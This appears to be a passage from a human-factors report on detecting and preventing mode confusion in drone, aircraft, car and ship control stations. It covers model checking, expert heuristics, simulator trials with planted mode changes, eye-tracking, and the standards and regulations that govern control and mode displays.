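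*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) describes a newer approach in which a program learns the operator's list of states from a computer simulation of human thinking. When a joint simulation of person and machine contradicts the list, the program corrects it. The analyst doesn't have to write the list by hand, but the result still depends on how well the simulated person resembles a real one.

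Even a correct list leaves out problems caused by excessive demands on the operator's attention or by difficulty in recalling the right knowledge, which Rushby acknowledges his method cannot detect. In the model of the repaired drone, the operator knows about RETURN as soon as the label appears, but finding out whether real operators notice the label requires a test with people.

Analysts can widen the search before that stage. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts a method of hazard analysis that covers people, software and organisations together. The method is less exact than model checking, but it can include causes such as skipped handovers and poor training, which contributed to many of the accidents at control stations.

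### Expert review

In a heuristic review, specialists examine a design against a list of general principles, or heuristics. They can do this in an afternoon with only drawings of the screens. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) proposes 14 heuristics for machines that share a task with people.

One of them, on modes, is that the display should convey the current mode, how the system works in that mode, what its goals are and what will make it change to another. The user should get clear notice of a mode change, and the current mode should always be visible. A reviewer who applied this to the drone would see that AUTO does not show the drone's goal, since it covers both hovering and flying home, and that nothing on the screen warns of a mode change when the battery runs low.

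Another principle is that users must be able to take full control. The drone would still fail this test with new labels, because the stick does nothing in Return. Jalaeian and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to override it. Two crashes killed 346 people. A third principle is that the display should help people see when the automation is using false information, even if the automation cannot detect this itself. On the *Royal Majesty*, such a display would have shown the Loran-C position beside the GPS position.

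Jalaeian and colleagues derived their list of heuristics from a review of 120 articles and revised it in two rounds. First, eight practitioners used it to evaluate five designs. Then 13 others each applied it to two technologies, rating every principle from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied) and giving reasons. These rounds improved the wording but did not measure how many real problems reviewers find or miss. Jalaeian and colleagues write that the heuristics still need empirical evaluation.

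A reviewer is likely to spot a missing label or an unannounced change. The MD-88 problem would be much harder for a reviewer to find, because each step looks sensible by itself and the problem arises only when three events occur in a particular order.

### Planting a mode change in a simulator

A simulator trial shows what people actually do, but it can cover only a few situations. Suppose a mode problem would affect one crew in 20 on a typical mission. The chance of seeing it at least once among 22 crews, the number in the NASA study, is 1 − 0.95²², or about 68 per cent. If it would affect one crew in 100, the chance falls to about 20 per cent. Even if none of the 22 crews has trouble, the true rate could be as high as about 13 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

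Experimenters therefore trigger the mode change deliberately instead of waiting for it. To test the drone's display, they could let the battery run low while the operator is busy filming, and measure how long the operator takes to react. Half the participants would have the AUTO label and half the separate labels. If both groups took equally long, the separate labels would not be helping operators react sooner, regardless of the model's results. The 1995 experiment with airline pilots used deliberate mode changes of this kind.

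Participants who have been surprised by one planted mode change will watch the mode label more closely than they would at work. Each person should therefore face only one or two planted changes, hidden among ordinary events, so the trial needs more people. Planted changes also cannot show how often such changes would happen in service.

As in the driving studies, suitable behaviour does not prove that the operator knew the mode, so the experimenter also has to ask.

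### Pausing to ask, and tracking the eyes

One way to test operators' mode awareness is to pause the simulator, hide the screens and ask them questions, as in the FleetScape trial. The three sources of mode problems that Degani and colleagues identified suggest three questions: Which mode is the drone in? What will it do if you move the stick? What will make it change mode next? An operator of the original drone might answer "Auto" to the first question, which matches the display, but get the second wrong.

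Some correct answers will be guesses. Suppose 70 per cent of participants name the right mode out of three, and those who do not know choose at random. If k is the share who know, then k + (1 − k)/3 = 0.70, so k is 0.55. The share of correct answers may therefore overstate how many users the display informs.

Asking participants questions during pauses reveals false beliefs that have not yet led to an error. But the pauses interrupt the work, and participants who have answered one question about modes will start checking the mode in case there is another. Mixing in questions about other things, such as battery level and position, helps reduce this. Questions also have to be specific, and the FleetScape participants were not asked for each drone's mode.

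Eye-tracking records whether and when operators look at the mode label, without interrupting them. It can show that a label is in the wrong place or that its changes attract no attention. But the 747-400 study found that looking at a label does not guarantee understanding it.

Combining the two methods can help identify a remedy. If an operator never looked at RETURN and gives the wrong mode, the display needs to signal the change more noticeably, perhaps with a sound. If the operator looked at it and still expects the stick to work, the message needs to be clearer or the training better. An operator who answers correctly without looking has probably worked out the mode from the drone's movement, which won't work when Hold and Return look alike from the ground.

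Model checking can supply scripts that make these trials more productive. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined it with simulated pilots to find automation surprises early in design, and experimenters can use its results with real pilots in much the same way. To trigger the surprise on the MD-88, a crew had to change the climb rate during the short period when the autopilot was levelling off, which few crews would do by chance. Once the model checker has found that sequence, an experimenter playing the air traffic controller can ask for a faster climb at that moment.

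## What standards and regulations require of a control station

Some documents on control stations are law, some bind a manufacturer only through a contract, and others are advice. So a designer who finds a confusing mode before a system enters service may have no legal duty to fix it.

Airliners have the most detailed binding rules. In the online US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* covers everything the pilots operate from their seats, and *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* covers the autopilot and autothrottle. A manufacturer has to show the FAA that a new design meets both. The FAA explains how in two advisory circulars, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) and *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014). The 2013 circular describes its guidance as "neither mandatory nor regulatory in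 nature", and manufacturers may propose other methods.

The US military's general human-engineering standard, MIL-STD-1472, and ASTM F1166, the marine standard that the NTSB urged the Navy to follow after the *McCain* collision, bind a contractor only if the contract cites them. NASA's guidelines for remote pilot stations, by Alan Hobbs and Beth Lyall, are advisory. Newer rules cover automated cars (UN Regulation 157), high-risk AI systems (Article 14 of the EU's AI Act), autonomous ships (a code from the International Maritime Organization) and long-distance drone flights (the FAA's Part 108).

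| Document | Who has to follow it | Edition or status |
|---|---|---|
| Section 25.1302 | Manufacturers seeking approval for an airliner design | 2013 text, in force |
| Section 25.1329 | The same manufacturers | 2006 text, in force |
| The two FAA circulars | Nobody | 2013, and 2014 with later changes |
| MIL-STD-1472 | Contractors whose contract cites it | Edition H, September 2020 |
| ASTM F1166 | Shipbuilders whose contract cites it | Revised from time to time, so the contract should name an edition |
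| NASA guidelines | Nobody | 2016 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Makers of certain Level 3 cars, in countries that apply it | In force since 2021 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| IMO code | Nobody yet | Mandatory version planned for 2032 |
| Part 108 | Nobody yet | Under government review on 3 December 2026 |

An airliner generally has to meet the rules in force when its maker applied for approval. Many aircraft now in service were designed before either of these texts existed, as was the Boeing 777 that crashed at San Francisco.

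### Rules for telling controls apart

Section 25.1302 requires controls to be "clear and unambiguous". Section 25.1329 requires the function and direction of autopilot controls to be "plainly indicated on, or adjacent to, each control" where necessary to prevent confusion. Neither section sets a minimum distance between controls. An older rule, section 25.781, prescribes shapes for some knobs, including the wheel and flap shapes that Chapanis introduced in 1943.

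The circulars are more specific. The FAA lists form, colour, location, motion, effect and labelling as ways to make controls distinguishable, and warns that colour alone is usually not enough. Its guidance on autopilots records that pilots in service have confused the speed and heading knobs, and have entered wrong values through a single control that sets several targets, like the knob on the Air Inter A320. The FAA asks designers to address these errors but does not prohibit shared knobs.

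MIL-STD-1472F, from 1999, set a minimum of 50 mm and a preferred distance of 100 mm between levers that an operator reaches for one at a time. The flap and condition levers at Syracuse were about an inch (25 mm) apart, so a contract that enforced the minimum would have ruled out their layout.

Designers can also add too much protection. Section 25.1302 requires equipment to help crews manage the errors that trained people can reasonably be expected to make, and the FAA accepts guards, interlocks and confirmation steps for this purpose. But it cautions against putting so many on an engine shutdown control that the crew cannot stop the engine in time, and it warns that crews may find ways around protections that become a nuisance. The designer of an MQ-9 condition lever faces the same trade-off, although the airliner rule does not apply to drones.

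#### What drone pilots reported to NASA

NASA's guidelines cover matters that cockpit rules leave out, such as lost links and the transfer of control between ground stations. As part of the research behind the guidelines, Hobbs, Cardoza and Null asked drone pilots, two at a time, to recall a hazardous situation or an error. *Identification of Human Factors in Unmanned Aviation via Pilot Incident Reports* describes these focus groups, which had gathered about 40 incidents using much the same method as Fitts and Jones in 1947.

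The crew of a 300-pound aircraft had reassigned a button labelled "parachute drop" to a payload function. During a proficiency check, they discovered that pressing it also cut the engine to idle, and the pilot had to recover from a dive. Another pilot regularly pressed a red emergency button while the aircraft was on the ground to switch off the stabilisation system, so that moving control surfaces would not hit the ground crew. In flight, he pressed it out of habit when he meant to lower the landing gear. The aircraft banked 20 degrees with its nose down before he recovered.

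A third incident resembled the accident at Nogales. A crew tested the transfer of control while the aircraft was parked, but the receiving station had its usual in-flight settings, with power at 80 per cent and the parking brake off. The engine revved and the aircraft jumped its chocks.

Volunteers reported these incidents from memory, so the reports cannot show how often such errors happen. They are more useful for checking what a standard covers. A rule on the distance between buttons would not have prevented any of the three. The FAA's advice that a label should list all of a control's functions would have helped with the parachute button if someone had relabelled it after the change. The transfer incident calls for a check that the two stations' settings match. After the red-button incident, the operators changed the procedure so that pilots switched off stabilisation from the keyboard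 and no longer practised the dangerous movement before every flight.

### Rules for indicating the mode

Section 25.1329 is unusually specific about modes. The system must show the crew which mode is active, which modes are armed and when the mode changes, even if the system drops back to another mode by itself. A switch that merely points to the selected mode does not count as showing it. An inspector can check both requirements by going through the modes one at a time. When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a warning they can see and hear. When the autothrottle disengages, the rule requires only a caution.

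A design can meet these requirements and still leave the crew unaware of the mode. On Asiana 214, the display correctly showed "HOLD", and the autothrottle was still connected, so a disengagement caution would not have gone off. The FAA notes in its circular that a mode label alone may be too unclear or too easy to miss, especially when the crew are busy. It asks manufacturers to consider what would happen if the crew missed a mode change, and to add an alert if necessary.

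The FAA circular also recommends showing armed and engaged modes in different places and different colours. When an armed mode engages, the display should draw attention to it briefly, for example for ten seconds. The circular specifically names altitude capture as a mode that the display should announce, because a pilot's actions may have different effects during the short time it is active, as they did on the MD-88.

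Edition F of MIL-STD-1472 required a computer interface with several modes to remind the user which one was current. It left the form of the reminder to the designer.

#### Cars, ships and AI systems

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. While the system is active, the car must show a standard symbol and a second indication that is easy to notice from the corner of the eye, for instance on the rim of the steering wheel. The second indication must change when the car asks the driver to take over. The request must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request starts before it begins to stop by itself.

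A separate regulation, number 171, has covered Level 2 assistance since 2024. A broader UN regulation on automated driving was due for a vote in June 2026 and, if adopted then, would take effect in 2027 at the earliest.

Shipping has no equivalent in force. The IMO scheduled a voluntary code on autonomous ships for May 2026 and a mandatory one from 1 January 2032. At the end of 2026, no mandatory IMO code specifies how a remote operation centre must display a ship's mode, so the country where the ship is registered has to decide what to accept.

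Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "appropriate human-machine interface tools" so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not mention modes. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, override its output and stop it with a "stop" button or something similar. The article is specific only about remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

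The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They apply to few of the control stations described so far, because the Act exempts military systems, and for aircraft, cars and ships' equipment, Article 14 applies only once EU lawmakers write it into the rules for those industries.

### What counts as a test with users

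The FAA accepts five kinds of evidence that a cockpit meets section 25.1302. A manufacturer can describe, analyse, evaluate or test the design, or argue that it resembles an approved one. Evaluations can use anything from a partial mock-up to an aircraft in flight, and a certification official is usually not present. Tests come near the end of the programme, when the design is almost final, and officials attend.

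The more novel, complex or interconnected a feature is, the stronger the evidence has to be. Analysis is not enough to show that a new type of control works in vibration or poor light, so the manufacturer has to test it. For a new way of managing displays, the FAA recommends trying realistic scenarios in a simulator or in flight.

Much therefore depends on whether the FAA and the manufacturer agree that something is new. Arguing from similarity lets the manufacturer avoid repeating work on a proven design, but it can also carry an old weakness into a new aircraft. The FAA also warns that two features approved on separate aircraft may clash in the same cockpit.

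The choice of pilots for an evaluation also matters, because a test pilot who helped to develop an autopilot will predict its mode changes better than an airline captain in his first month on the aircraft. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), an industry body, acknowledges in *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation* that current guidance lacks detailed criteria for choosing representative pilots. The manufacturers have an interest in how strict such criteria become, but here they are admitting a gap in their own practice. GAMA's work followed recommendations made after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A GAMA review (2023) sorted those recommendations into 12 topics, including assumptions about crews and how quickly pilots respond.

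Outside aviation, the requirements are looser still. MIL-STD-1472 mainly sets design criteria, and its companion, MIL-STD-46855, covers the human-engineering programme, including tests with users. Both apply only through a contract. The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds they have defined in advance, but it does not specify a test of whether the human overseer notices a fault in time.

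### Why the early Predator stations escaped

The Predator began in 1994 as a demonstration project, and US forces were flying it over Bosnia the next year. The airliner rules did not apply to its ground station. Section 25.1302 covers equipment on an airliner's flight deck and came much later, and the US armed forces judge the airworthiness of their own aircraft.

Office standards did not fit drone control stations either. ANSI/HFES-100, the American ergonomic standard for computer workstations, is voluntary, and the Predator's early consoles had throttles and levers as well as screens and keyboards. Nobody had written a standard specifically for the controls and displays of drone stations. Waraich (2013), in *Heterogeneous Design Approach for Ground Control Stations to Marginalize Human Factors Mishaps*, blames much of this on haste, saying that demand for military drones was so strong that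 developers skipped the usual standardisation and field testing.

Earlier studies that he cites found human factors in up to 69 per cent of drone accidents, and traced up to a quarter of those to the physical design of the controls and displays. That is at most about 17 per cent of all drone accidents.

Waraich proposes applying the office standard, ANSI/HFES-100, to drone control stations. He compared the input devices and displays of 20 US military drone stations with those in the standard and found them up to 98 per cent similar, because automation had replaced many of the levers with a mouse and keyboard. The standard could improve these stations' keyboards, screens and seating, but the work differs from office work even where the devices are similar. An office worker can usually undo a wrong keypress, and an office standard is not designed to stop a lever from changing its function when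 a pilot changes consoles.

#### Civil drones and Part 108

Civil drones may soon be in a comparable position. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most commercial drones in the United States now have to stay within sight of the pilot or an observer unless the operator has a waiver. The proposed Part 108 rule would make longer flights routine. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes the rule as "performance-based", meaning that it sets the result an operator must achieve more than the method. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the rule would allow drones of up to 1,320 pounds without requiring a traditional airworthiness certificate.

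The FAA sent the final Part 108 rule for White House review on 10 July 2026, but its contents were not public, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). If a large drone does not need a traditional certificate, its control station would not go through the process that enforces mode rules on airliners. The information the station must show the operator would then depend heavily on the technical standards that the FAA accepts instead.

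### Numbers or general words

A requirement is measurable if two inspectors with the same equipment would agree on whether a control station meets it. Few of the requirements on controls and modes are measurable, though legibility requirements often are. The table compares the wording of some requirements.

| Requirement | Source | Can an inspector measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Levers at least 50 mm apart | MIL-STD-1472, edition F | Yes, with a ruler |
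| Switch position does not count as mode indication | Section 25.1329 | Yes, by inspection |
| A more insistent takeover request within four seconds | UN Regulation 157 | The time, yes, though "more insistent" needs defining |
| New mode highlighted for a "suitable, but brief, period" | FAA circular | Only if the parties adopt the ten-second example |
| System behaviour "predictable and unambiguous" | Section 25.1302 | No, this needs judgement or a trial |
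| "Appropriate human-machine interface tools" | AI Act, Article 14 | No |

Section 25.1329 forbids an autopilot to create a potential hazard when the crew apply force against it. The FAA supplements this general rule with a figure, noting that on some aircraft, 25 pounds of force has counted as a deliberate attempt to overpower the autopilot outside the approach. It also warns against letting the automatic trim build up a dangerous imbalance while the pilot is pushing, as happened at Nagoya.

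#### The case for general wording

Rules that set fixed dimensions go out of date. A rule about the gap between levers does not help with a touchscreen, where a designer can move or resize every control in software. Guidance goes out of date too. AIN's *FAA Seeks Input on Updated Flightdeck Controls Draft Advisory Circular* (2026) reports that the FAA proposed replacing its 2011 circular on cockpit controls in 2026, partly to cover newer technology. The FAA argues that rigid standardisation can be a barrier to better products and may reduce everyone to the lowest common denominator.

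A console can meet every measurable requirement and still mislead its operator, as the lever that changed its function did at Nogales. A rule that behaviour must be predictable covers that fault. It also requires the manufacturer, who knows the design best, to show that trained people can use the console.

#### The case against it

The FAA acknowledges that compliance with rules about human abilities is often "subject to interpretation" and that findings may vary. A manufacturer under pressure to deliver will tend to interpret "clear" generously, and an official who disagrees has no numerical limit to cite. Hawley saw this with "positive human control" on Patriot, and the interface requirements in Directive 3000.09 have the same weakness.

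General wording also gives the least help to small companies, which need it most. A large aircraft maker employs specialists who can design tests for a term like "unambiguous", but a small drone company may have none and would probably get more use from a list of distances, colours and alarm priorities. Numbers also help buyers, who can reject a drawing with levers only 25 mm apart before anyone builds the console.

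#### Measuring the result

A rule can also leave the design open and set a numerical target for how well people perform with it. The FAA's circular comes close to this in its guidance on icons. A manufacturer who replaces text labels with icons should show that crews work at least as fast as they would with text and make no more errors, or that any difference has no adverse effect on safety or workload.

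The same approach would work for modes. Suppose a contract required trained operators to name the new mode within five seconds of an unexpected change, at least 95 per cent of the time. A test with 20 operators would be too small to prove this, because even if all 20 succeeded, the true success rate could be as low as 86 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The manufacturer would need to test 59 operators, all of whom succeeded. That is expensive for an airliner and probably too expensive for a small drone maker, so a practical rule might set a lower threshold for the trial and keep a few fixed requirements, such as the ban on using switch position as the mode indicator.
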